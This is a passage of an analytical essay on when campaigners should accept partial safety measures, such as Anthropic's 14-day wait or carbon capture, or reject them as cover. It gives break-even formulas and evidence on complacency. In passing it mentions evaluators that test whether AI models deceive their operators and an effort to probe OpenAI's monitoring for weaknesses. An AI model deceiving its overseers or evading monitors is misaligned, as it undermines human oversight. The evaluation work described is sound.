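# When advocates reject partial safety measures as cover for the status quo

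## Partial measures and the charge that they protect the status quo

Campaigners against a dangerous activity often get offers that would reduce the harm but let the activity continue. A power company might offer to capture part of the carbon from its chimneys, or an egg producer might offer larger cages. Some campaigners accept and keep pressing for more, while others refuse because they think the improvement will make the activity look respectable and help it survive. Campaigners have long disagreed about this in environmental politics, public health, arms control and animal advocacy, and the same dispute now divides people who worry about artificial intelligence.

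The AI company Anthropic made an offer of this sort at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He also said that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first brake on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, but he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Eleven days before the announcement, more than 100 protesters stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan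 (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Nolan also reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

Two people who both want AI companies to stop disagree sharply about the offer. One of them, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, still called the essay a step in the right direction. His group's model suggests that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay slows progress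 by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. Lifland called the 14 days "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising the technique.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) dismissed Amodei's offer to wait 14 days per generation of models in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, which would make the total delay 84 days. He wrote that he would normally be delighted by three extra months of life, but found the offer contemptible because Amodei could instead abandon the project altogether. He compared it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

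Lifland welcomed the offer and Häggström scorned it, even though Häggström credited the wait with more delay. His figure of 84 days is deliberately generous, and the two were not measuring quite the same thing, but the size of the delay alone cannot explain why they disagreed. Lifland was comparing the wait with no wait, whereas Häggström was comparing it with stopping.

A *partial measure* removes some of a harm while the activity that causes it goes on. It could remove nine tenths of the harm and still be partial. The *full remedy* is the change the advocates want in the end, such as a ban, a phase-out or a halt. A measure provides *cover* when it makes the activity look dealt with and therefore easier to continue. It can do this even when the people behind it are sincere.

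Advocates can practise *conditional acceptance*, which means taking a partial measure while saying publicly that it is not enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has defended the view that AI companies should stop unilaterally, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he judged Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate". He still backed several of the proposals for legislation in Dario Amodei's essay, including keeping AI companies' legal liability intact under new federal rules.

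### Three objections

People who turn down a partial measure may mean any of three things, and they often mean several at once.

Advocates who make this charge may mean that the measure does not work. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would not change what the company did. Another commenter replied that it would be egregious to use such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, and that someone inside would blow the whistle. Neither had evidence about the company's schedule, though such evidence could settle the question. The French group CeSIA made a related complaint about the Paris Call, a set of AI safety promises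 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported CeSIA's verdict that the text lacks teeth.

Another objection grants that the measure works but holds that it makes the full remedy less likely. The 14-day wait might buy two weeks, for example, but also lead so many legislators to believe the companies have the problem under control that a bill fails. Whether the two weeks gained outweigh the loss of the law is hard to calculate, because it means comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Rejecting a measure on these grounds is a *strategic refusal*, and its merit depends entirely on the forecast behind it.

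Finally, people may object that taking part is wrong in itself. Someone who thinks a company is gambling with everyone's life may refuse to help it do so more carefully, even if helping would lower the risk. The writer Scott Alexander named one view of this kind SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes it as the view that companies that take the danger seriously have a moral duty to stop even if their rivals race on, and that their employees should quit. Alexander criticizes the view, so its supporters might word it differently. But Häggström accepts the label, and he appeals to what he calls an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, unconditionally.

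Häggström's post shows why it is useful to keep the objections separate. He complains that 14 days is far too short, and he also holds that Anthropic must stop regardless of what OpenAI does. A wait of 140 days would largely answer the complaint about length, since six such waits come to more than two years, but it would not change the duty to stop. He does not raise the strategic objection that the 14 days will make a halt harder to get. An opponent who answers him with better estimates of delay, or with reassurance about the politics, will miss much of what he means.

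The objections also sit awkwardly together. A measure that does nothing can be excellent cover, since the activity continues at no cost, but only if people believe in it. Once everyone knows that a promise is empty, it reassures nobody. A measure that works very well may drain support from the campaign too, for the less suspicious reason that less harm remains to campaign about. Calling that "cover" would be a mistake, or at least an exaggeration. The worry has most force where the measure looks a good deal more effective than it is. (Refusal can also serve as a badge of loyalty, a *purity test*, and people who use it that way can borrow whichever of the three arguments is to hand.)

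### Four routes to protecting the status quo

The strategic objection needs a mechanism. Its defenders offer four, and each involves a different group of people changing what they do.

- Complacency: the public or its leaders relax because something is under way. A government that expects machines to pull carbon out of the air in 2050 cuts emissions less today.
- Pre-emption: voluntary restraint persuades lawmakers that they need not make binding rules. An industry publishes a code of conduct in the month when a committee takes up a bill.
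- Lock-in: the measure creates people or institutions with a stake in the activity. A farmer who has just borrowed money for larger cages has a new reason to fight a ban on cages.
- Diversion of effort: advocates spend themselves on the measure. A campaigner who gives a year to the wording of a company's testing policy does not give that year to a law.

These mechanisms can occur together, but they leave different evidence. Complacency should show up in surveys and experiments, and pre-emption in the history of bills. Lock-in should show up in who lobbies against the next reform, and diversion in the budgets and diaries of campaign groups. Evidence for one is therefore poor evidence for another, and an advocate who says only that a measure "protects the status quo" has not identified which mechanism is at work.

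Critics of AI companies raise pre-emption most readily. After Amodei published an essay on slowing AI down in September 2026, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking, "Should the AI industry be permitted to police and regulate itself?" He pointed out that Amodei ran the company that was winning the race. However, Amodei's November essay asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is hard to square with an aim of avoiding law. This request does not rule out pre-emption, since a company can call for rules in general while lobbying against each bill, but it means the voluntary steps alone are not enough to prove the charge.

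"Pre-empt" also has a narrower legal meaning in American politics, where a federal statute pre-empts state laws when it overrides them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal AI bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The usual vocabulary for the charge comes from environmental politics. In a 1986 essay on the hotel industry, Jay Westerveld, an American field biologist, discussed the cards that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. He concluded that the real aim was often to cut laundry bills, and he called this "greenwash". He adapted the word from "whitewashing", which had meant concealing faults since the 17th century. The suffix "-wash" later spread to many other causes.

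In technology, this charge is known as "ethics washing". During the 2010s AI companies set up ethics boards and published principles, and critics began to suspect that the principles were meant to keep regulators away. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted much of this suspicion and wrote that the word "ethics" had become a weapon "in support of deregulation, self-regulation or hands-off governance". Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, describe cases in which firms and governments bring in philosophers for show, and the philosophers may not be in a position to notice.

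Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a LessWrong post of 1 July 2022. He began with the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and has reportedly spent many millions on advertisements about it. He argued that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to misrepresent their projects as helping. His AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted that he had not spoken to anyone there. A second forum post, in January 2023, described some typical methods of safetywashing, such as featuring a safety team in publicity while giving it little power, and two harms: a false sense of security, and a weaker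 incentive for companies to do expensive safety work.

The word has since acquired a narrower sense. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied it to benchmarks, the standard tests used to score AI models. If scores on a "safety" benchmark rise whenever a model becomes more capable overall, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety without anyone lying.

All these words accuse someone of making a thing look better than it is. They fit the objection that a measure does not work or that it makes people complacent. They fit much less well when a measure does what its makers promised and the complaint is about its political effects. Scholl partly recognized this. He thought the towel cards probably helped the environment a little and that some of the people who put them up cared. Campaigners who call a real improvement "washing" have moved from a charge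 about honesty to one about strategy, which needs its own evidence.

Bietti objects in turn to habitual suspicion, which she calls "ethics bashing". Critics identify ethics with the boards and self-governance schemes that companies have set up, and so dismiss the whole subject. In her account, these critics treat moral philosophy as a façade, a rival to political organising or an ivory-tower pastime, and lose a tool they could have used to judge the companies' schemes. She is defending a form of inquiry, and does not argue that company ethics boards deserve trust. Applied by analogy to AI safety, her argument gives good support to research that could expose a dangerous model, but rather little to a company's promise to behave.

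### The AI measures and the organisations

The partial measures in dispute in AI are mostly of four kinds. A *voluntary commitment* is a safety promise by an AI company that no law enforces, such as the Paris Call or the 14-day wait. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. An *evaluation*, or eval, is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run by its developer or an outside body. *Interpretability* is research that tries to explain what happens inside a model, which its developers currently see mostly as numbers.

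Three outside evaluators come up repeatedly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists among its aims an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who run them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer covered in December 2025, found that AI was making it possible for novices to do dangerous laboratory work. Evaluators of this kind work closely with the companies they assess. In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, and it also described how one of its employees had spent three weeks helping to test OpenAI's internal monitoring for weaknesses.

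PauseAI is a volunteer network that Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023. According to LongtermWiki, its core demand is an international pause on training frontier models until someone proves them safe. ControlAI is a nonprofit that lobbies politicians to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Both groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions and religious organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the three, spent most of its first two decades on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe and now argues for an international halt.

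## The argument for refusal, premise by premise

A campaign group that turns down a partial measure for strategic reasons relies on an argument with three premises, whether or not it spells them out:

1. The measure leaves most of the harm in place.
2. Accepting it makes the full remedy less likely, or delays it.
3. That loss outweighs the harm the measure removes.

If all three hold, the group should refuse.

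TheClean.org, an American coalition that wanted an economy based on renewable energy, opposed a 2009 climate bill on roughly these grounds. The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. In a statement quoted in *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2016), the coalition raised the second premise as a question. It asked how the public would react when President Obama signed the bill with great fanfare: "Will they see it as a 'win'—that the problem is solved?" If so, the coalition wondered how anyone would mobilize people for the steps still needed. This worry alone doesn't settle whether the coalition was right to oppose the bill, because that also depends on how much carbon the bill would have kept out of the air.

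The first premise is false if the measure removes most of the harm. Here too, that depends on what people compare the measure with. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduced on LessWrong, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and six weeks is close to nothing by comparison.

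The second premise is false if accepting the partial measure doesn't reduce the chance of getting the full remedy. This includes cases where the full remedy never had a chance. We need evidence from particular cases to tell whether partial measures make people complacent or prevent stronger laws.

The third premise is easy to leave out, but the decision depends on it. A measure may leave most of the harm in place and set back the campaign for a ban, but refusing it can still be a mistake if the ban was unlikely anyway.

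### The break-even share

Simple algebra shows how much a measure must achieve to be worth accepting. The harm equals 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the full remedy arrives. The chance of the full remedy is *p* if advocates refuse the measure and *q* if they accept it, and *r* is the share of the harm that the measure removes.

If advocates refuse, all the harm continues unless the full remedy comes, so the expected harm is 1 − *p*. If they accept, a share 1 − *r* continues unless the full remedy comes, so the expected harm is (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). Acceptance is better when

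(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) < 1 − *p*

which rearranges to

*r* > (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even share*, the share of the harm a partial measure must remove for acceptance to be better than refusal.

Suppose a ban has a 20% chance of passing if advocates refuse a partial measure and a 15% chance if they accept it. The break-even share is 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. Accepting cuts the campaign's chance of winning by a quarter, but even a weak measure makes up for that. Now suppose the ban has a 60% chance if they refuse and a 30% chance if they accept. The break-even share is 0.30/0.70, or about 43%, and many real measures would fall short. Refusal makes most sense when a campaign is close to winning and has good reason to think the measure would stop it from doing so.

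The break-even share can never be larger than *p*. For a given *p*, it is highest when *q* is zero, which means that accepting the measure ends all hope of the full remedy, and it then equals *p*. So a measure that removes a larger share of the harm than *p* is worth taking even if it ends any chance of a ban. An advocate can judge such a measure without estimating *q*, which is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Within this model, someone who gives an international halt to AI development a 10% chance has no strategic reason to refuse a measure that removes 15% of the risk.

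Often the full remedy is likely to come eventually and the worry is about delay. Suppose it comes after *T* years if advocates refuse and after *T* + *d* years if they accept. Refusal means *T* years of full harm. Acceptance means *T* + *d* years of harm at the reduced rate 1 − *r*. Acceptance is better when

*r* > *d* / (*T* + *d*).

If a ban is five years away and the measure would delay it by two, the break-even share is 2/7, or about 29%. If the ban is 20 years away, the same delay matters much less, because the break-even share is only about 9%.

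The first formula leaves out timing. If the full remedy would take years to arrive, the partial measure would reduce harm in the meantime, even if the campaign eventually wins. Counting that benefit makes the case for acceptance somewhat stronger.

### When the numbers behave differently

So far *r* has been positive, but it can be negative, because a measure that reassures people may lead them to do the dangerous activity more. If a safety device makes each use of a product 20% less harmful, a 25% rise in use cancels the benefit, and a larger rise leaves more harm than before. A measure that increases harm is worth refusing unless it improves the chances of the full remedy.

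The chance *q* can also exceed *p*. If a ban has a 20% chance after refusal and 30% after acceptance, the break-even share is about −14%, so advocates should accept a measure that does nothing, or even one that does slight harm. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies strategy for animal advocates, lists several ways in which reforms to farm conditions could help later campaigns. Advocates may build relationships with companies and journalists, the reforms may make animal farming more expensive, and the public may get angrier on learning how badly animals fare on supposedly improved farms. The institute also lists ways reforms could hurt, such as a company resisting further change once its image has improved. It reported in 2017 that most researchers in its field thought the momentum from reforms probably outweighed the complacency.

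The same disagreement appeared early in the argument over responsible scaling policies. In *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea, wrote that these policies made effective regulation more likely because they gave regulators existing practices to build on and made serious precautions seem legitimate. So he thought *q* was higher than *p*. He added that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies made effective regulation harder. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the policies distracted from efforts to prevent harm and created a perception of safety that let companies keep scaling their models. If the commenter is right, *q* is lower than *p* and *r* may be negative as well. Neither had much evidence in 2023, and Christiano said he was not an expert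 on the politics.

For a catastrophe that can happen only once, *r* has to mean the share of its probability that the measure removes. A measure that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 6% has an *r* of 40%, even though a disaster that still happens is as bad as before. Estimates of *r* vary widely. Christiano thought that a very good responsible scaling policy might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, an *r* of 90%. In the discussion on the Alignment Forum, one commenter first estimated a reduction of about 1.15-fold, an *r* of 13%, and after some argument raised it to about 1.25-fold, an *r* of 20%. The same commenter has since disowned a similarly gloomy forecast about what a treaty could achieve. In the example with a break-even share of 43%, Christiano's estimate supports accepting the measure and the commenter's supports refusing it. But Christiano explained in the discussion that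 his tenfold cut assumed international coordination to regulate AI, so it does not justify an *r* anywhere near 90% for a single company's voluntary policy.

Measures that delay AI development are even harder to convert into a share. Lifland estimates that the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's essay would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. How much risk this removes depends on what researchers and governments do with the extra months. If diplomats use them to negotiate a halt, the benefit shows up in *q* and hardly at all in *r*.

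The delay formula also needs an adjustment that favours refusal. It assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is reasonable for hens in cages but much less so for AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year for five years and 10% in each of the next two. A halt after five years exposes the world to a total risk of roughly 5%, and a halt after seven years to roughly 25%. A partial measure that caused the two-year delay would have to remove about 80% of the risk to be worth accepting, compared with 29% when the danger is constant. An advocate who expects AI to become much more dangerous soon therefore has a better case for refusal than the simple formula suggests, provided that the measure would delay the halt.

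The model also treats harm as equally bad whoever suffers it. A campaigner who refuses larger cages in the hope of a ban is willing to let today's hens suffer more so that later ones suffer less. Some people object to that, and others object to taking any part in the activity. Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* traces the long dispute over welfare reforms partly to ethical differences like these and partly to different forecasts, and the break-even share can help only with the forecasts.

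### Refusal as a bargaining move

Advocates sometimes refuse a measure because they expect a better offer. The formulas above leave this out, since they assume that refusal leads either to the full remedy or to nothing. Suppose a measure removes 20% of the harm, and refusing it gives an even chance of one that removes 60%. Refusal then removes 30% on average and is the better choice, even if a ban is impossible. The rule that a measure is worth taking whenever *r* exceeds *p* no longer holds.

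The standard model of this situation comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which studies local votes on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law set in advance, perhaps last year's budget or no money at all. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible, so he proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

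A bad fallback gives the person making the proposal more power. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is sound, voters will pay only for a modest replacement, or for none. If it is falling down, they will approve a far more expensive one than they would have chosen freely, because otherwise they are left with the old bridge. Romer and Rosenthal write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat." They proposed to test this on school districts in Oregon, where state law let each district raise a sum without a vote, depending on what it had spent in 1916. In many districts that sum was zero. The model predicts that those districts would end up with higher school budgets than similar districts with a generous fallback.

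Suppose restrictions on a dangerous activity are measured from 0 (none) to 100 (a ban), and the legislator with the deciding vote wants 40 and likes a law less the further it is from 40 in either direction. If the law stands at 0, advocates who control the proposal can get anything up to 80, since 80 is no further from 40 than 0 is. If they have already accepted a partial measure that moved the law to 20, the legislator is less dissatisfied with the law and will accept at most 60. If the partial measure moved the law to 40, the legislator will accept nothing stricter.

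This is a respectable argument for refusal, but it depends on who writes the proposal. Suppose the industry's allies control the agenda and want as few restrictions as possible. If the law is at 0, they propose nothing and it stays there. If advocates had accepted the partial measure, the law would have stayed at 20, because the deciding legislator would reject any attempt to weaken it. Campaigners outside government rarely decide which bill comes to a vote, so many of them would be using a strategy that depends on a power they don't have.

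Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote and assumed that the setter knows what every voter wants. Buisseret and Bernhardt add a second round, in which the first agreement becomes the fallback and an election may change both who proposes and who can veto. In their model, a reformer should hold back now if she expects reformers to control both positions later, because leaving people dissatisfied allows a larger change then. She should also hold back if she expects opponents to control both, because a bigger reform now would give them more discontent to exploit when they reverse it. If she expects each side to control one position, nothing will pass later, so she should accept whatever reform she can get now.

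An agenda setter who can keep making proposals may not need to hold back. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that such a setter has dictatorial power if she can adapt each proposal to the current default and can always find a next step that suits both her and the voters. An advocate in that position could treat a partial measure as a first step.

Buisseret and Bernhardt's British example of holding back is the defeat of a plan to reform the House of Lords in 1969. The Labour government wanted to restrict the voting rights of hereditary peers and weaken the chamber's power to delay laws. Michael Foot led a group of left-wing Labour members against the plan because they wanted to abolish the Lords and feared that reform would give it more legitimacy and a longer life. Hereditary peers kept their seats for another 30 years, until an Act of 1999 removed all but 92 of them,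 according to *House of Lords Act 1999*, a history page by Politics.co.uk. Another Act ended the remaining hereditary membership in 2026. The Lords has still not been abolished, 57 years after the plan's defeat, though it might have lasted just as long if the reform had passed.

### Between endorsing and opposing

The formulas compare two choices, but advocates can also accept a measure conditionally, stay silent about it, or oppose it until its sponsors meet a stated condition.

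Advocates who accept a measure conditionally try to keep its benefit while limiting the damage to their campaign. In the earlier example, accepting the measure cut the chance of a ban from 60% to 30%. If advocates can hold the chance at 50% by saying loudly that the measure is inadequate, the break-even share falls from 43% to 20%. The Sentience Institute found some support for this in the British campaign against slavery, where smaller reforms such as an 11-hour limit on the slave's working day seem to have helped the movement more than they hurt it. It thought this might have depended on advocates presenting the reforms as steps towards ending slavery, without exaggerating what they did for the enslaved. METR attached a similar warning to responsible scaling policies from the start, describing them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as a first step and saying it expected voluntary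 commitments to be insufficient.

When advocates accept a partial measure but say a stronger one is needed, the public may hear only the acceptance. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one commenter feared that people would take "responsible scaling policy" to mean that it was safe to push ahead. Another thought it quite possible to say in one statement that a pause would solve the problem and that a different policy was more likely to work in practice. A third doubted that the public would follow that much nuance.

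Silence makes sense when a measure will go ahead anyway. Anthropic does not need PauseAI's consent for its 14-day wait, so the wait removes the same amount of risk whatever PauseAI says about it. The value of *r* then does not affect the comparison, and a group need only ask whether praise, criticism or silence does most to advance the full remedy. Silence avoids endorsing the company, but it also gives up any chance to improve the measure. Criticism can do harm even here, if it discourages other companies from following. One participant in the 2023 discussion worried that attacks on published safety policies would encourage companies to say and do as little as possible. The participant suggested that critics of one company's policy also name the prominent companies that had published none, and say that publishing none was worse.

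A group that opposes a measure until its sponsors meet a condition has to say what that condition is. It might, for instance, oppose a federal AI bill until the bill leaves states free to pass stricter laws. This works as bargaining only if the sponsors need the group's support and believe it will keep its word once they have met the condition. Sponsors who can pass the bill without the group have no reason to meet its condition. If they need the group but find the condition too demanding, the bill may die and existing law will stay in place.

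## Do partial measures make people relax? Carbon capture and its relatives

Advocates who reject a partial measure often predict that people will relax once they have it. Climate researchers have tested this prediction for technologies that would limit global warming while people keep burning fossil fuels.

Carbon capture and storage separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory, then compresses the gas and pumps it underground. Carbon removal takes out carbon dioxide that is already in the air. Trees absorb it, machines can filter it out, and power stations can burn crops and bury the carbon those crops took in. Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with sulphur compounds sprayed into the upper atmosphere, but leaves the carbon dioxide in place. Volcanic eruptions can cool the planet temporarily in the same way. After Mount Tambora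 erupted in 1815, global temperatures fell by about half a degree and took until 1819 to recover.

Many environmental groups call these technologies "false solutions", a label they also often apply to nuclear power. In July 2021 more than 500 organisations signed an open letter urging the leaders of the United States and Canada to stop backing carbon capture. The signatories argued that it had not worked as promised and that it endangered people living near the plants and pipelines. They also objected on strategic grounds, arguing that it would keep the fossil fuel industry going.

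A good deal of evidence supports the complaint about carbon capture's performance. Mississippi Power gave up on capturing carbon at its Kemper County plant in 2017, after the project's cost reached about $7.5 billion. The owners of Petra Nova, a capture project at a Texas coal plant, shut it in 2020 when oil prices fell and restarted it only in 2023. By the mid-2020s the world's capture plants could take in roughly 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little over 0.1% of fossil fuel emissions. Even *Beyond ‘doing both’*, which treats carbon removal as crucial, refers to capture's "lacklustre history".

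Oil prices mattered to Petra Nova because its carbon dioxide went to an oil field. Most captured carbon dioxide has gone to *enhanced oil recovery*, in which operators inject the gas into an ageing field to push out more oil. They store about 82 kilograms of carbon underground for each extra barrel, but producing and burning the barrel releases between 117 and 155 kilograms. This adds carbon to the air unless the extra barrel replaces one that somebody would have produced anyway. If few barrels are replaced, the share of harm removed, *r* in the break-even formula, is negative.

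There is also a strong case for capture and removal. Cement works release carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, so clean electricity alone can't eliminate their emissions. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, examined ways to hold warming to 1.5 °C. The pathways that met this goal with little or no overshoot involved removing between 71 and 281 billion tonnes of carbon from the air by 2100, or roughly seven to 28 years of today's fossil fuel emissions. Markusson and McLaren, two British researchers who have done much to publicise the dangers of relying on carbon removal, see little or no hope of meeting climate targets without a significant amount of it, but they worry about what people will put off while they wait for it.

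### How much warming complacency could cause

In climate policy, mitigation usually means cutting emissions at their source. *Mitigation deterrence*, the complacency effect in this field, occurs when governments, companies or individuals cut emissions less, or later, because another climate measure exists or they expect one. *Attractions of delay*, by McLaren, Willis and colleagues, cites McLaren's 2020 estimate that deterrence caused by carbon removal could, in the worst case, add up to 1.4 °C of warming to a pathway that aims for 1.5 °C.

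McLaren reached this figure by adding up the carbon that could end up in the air through three mechanisms:

- Substitution and failure: planners let future removal take the place of cuts, and the removal never arrives. McLaren took the amounts of removal in climate models and assumed that 70% of it replaced cuts. This put between 50 and 229 billion tonnes of carbon at risk.
- Rebounds: removal projects cause emissions of their own, for instance when companies use the captured gas to produce oil or when farmers clear land for energy crops. He estimated 25 to 134 billion tonnes.
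- Imagined offsets: people put off cuts in the vague hope that somebody will clean up later. Suppose volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. McLaren estimated 182 to 297 billion tonnes.

He paired high figures for substitution with low figures for imagined offsets, because the more cuts removal has already replaced, the fewer remain for people to put off. The total came to between 371 and 545 billion tonnes of carbon. He then multiplied it by estimates of how much each trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet. The 1.4 °C figure combines the largest total with the highest warming estimate. With a middle estimate, the extra warming is between 0.6 and 0.9 °C.

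The calculation shows roughly how much is at stake if people relax, but it isn't evidence that they do. Imagined offsets account for 297 of the 371 billion tonnes at the low end of the total. To get the 297 billion, McLaren treated every remaining cut that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide as vulnerable. He also assumed that none of the promised removal would arrive, and he didn't account for the chance that a credible route to the target might encourage people to cut more. He presented the result as a plausible worst case, so campaigners who quote it as a forecast are misusing it.

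Researchers disagree about how much deterrence happens, partly because they look for it in different places. Deterrence is common in climate models, which are built to find the cheapest route to a temperature target, because removing carbon in 2070 often looks cheaper than closing a coal plant now. Researchers who study individuals mostly find that hearing about a technology does little to change a person's willingness to support or pay for emissions cuts. Others study who promotes the technology and how companies and governments build it into their plans, and they are much more likely to conclude that it causes delay.

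### Games and advertisements

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, describe a 2022 experiment that tested both complacency and the fear of it. Four players acted as citizens and a fifth as a policymaker. Each citizen had 100 tokens, worth a cent each, and a simulated disaster would wipe out everyone's money unless the citizens together paid in 160 tokens. The policymaker could not pay in but could use geoengineering at no cost, which would avert the disaster by itself if it worked and change nothing if it failed. The policymaker knew the chance of success, which ranged from 10% to 90%, but the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used it.

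The citizens contributed about the same amount either way. In a second experiment, the researchers didn't tell half the citizens the possible odds of success, so those citizens could imagine that the technology was almost sure to work. They still contributed about 50 tokens each, when an average of 40 was enough. The policymakers were more cautious. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of success, 99% of them used it, but only 39% did when it had a 10% chance, although it could only help the group. Andrews and colleagues infer that the policymakers expected citizens to contribute less in response. Some may instead have thought that a 10% chance was not worth taking, though they had nothing to lose by it. If the inference is right, the policymakers strategically rejected a helpful measure because they wrongly predicted how citizens would react.

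In another game, the option of geoengineering seems to have made people try harder. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, put 120 American students into groups of three for 15 rounds. Each student had 100 units of money per round and could invest some of it in reducing a loss that would hit the whole group. For the first five rounds nobody had geoengineering, and average investment was about 48 units in both halves of the experiment. After that, students in one half could use solar geoengineering after seeing how much their group had invested. Investment fell in both halves, as it usually does in such games, but it averaged 41 units in the later rounds among students with the geoengineering option and 32.6 among the others.

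The students probably invested more at the start because they feared what other members of their group would choose. They wanted different amounts of geoengineering, too much of it was costly, and the highest amount that any member chose applied to the whole group. Investing early reduced both the need for geoengineering and the damage that an over-eager member could do with it. Cherry and colleagues found that groups ended up with about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them. The game is therefore good evidence about partial measures that people find threatening, but a measure that everybody likes would not give them this reason to work harder.

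Merk and Wagner (2024) tested the question outside the laboratory in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. In three experiments, they showed about 340,000 people Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental group. Some advertisements were about cutting emissions, while others were about solar geoengineering or, in the later experiments, carbon removal. Merk and Wagner then counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

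In the first experiment, describing solar geoengineering as part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy made no significant difference to the number of likes. In the newsletter experiment, 2.06% of liberals who saw the message about cutting emissions signed up, compared with between 0.89% and 1.32% of those who saw a message about carbon removal or geoengineering. Sign-ups were also lower among moderates, and they were lower even when the advertisement warned readers not to let the technology distract them from cutting emissions. When the researchers used the same messages to attract likes, the results were mixed. Signing up for a newsletter is a weak sign of what somebody thinks about emissions, and people may just have found the unfamiliar subject less appealing. But it would be wrong to cite this study as showing no effect.

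More recent work on solar geoengineering also points to small effects. In a preregistered study, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found that balanced information about the technology did not lower average support for cutting emissions. The evidence on carbon removal is less settled, and Merk and Wagner note that some of it contradicts the idea that such technologies spur people to do more.

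### When a painless option lowers support for a tax

Six experiments published in 2019 give the complacency argument much better support. They tested whether a *nudge* would reduce support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton, which would cut emissions far more. A nudge is a policy that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives or making them much more expensive. In this case, power companies would enrol households in renewable electricity unless they opted out.

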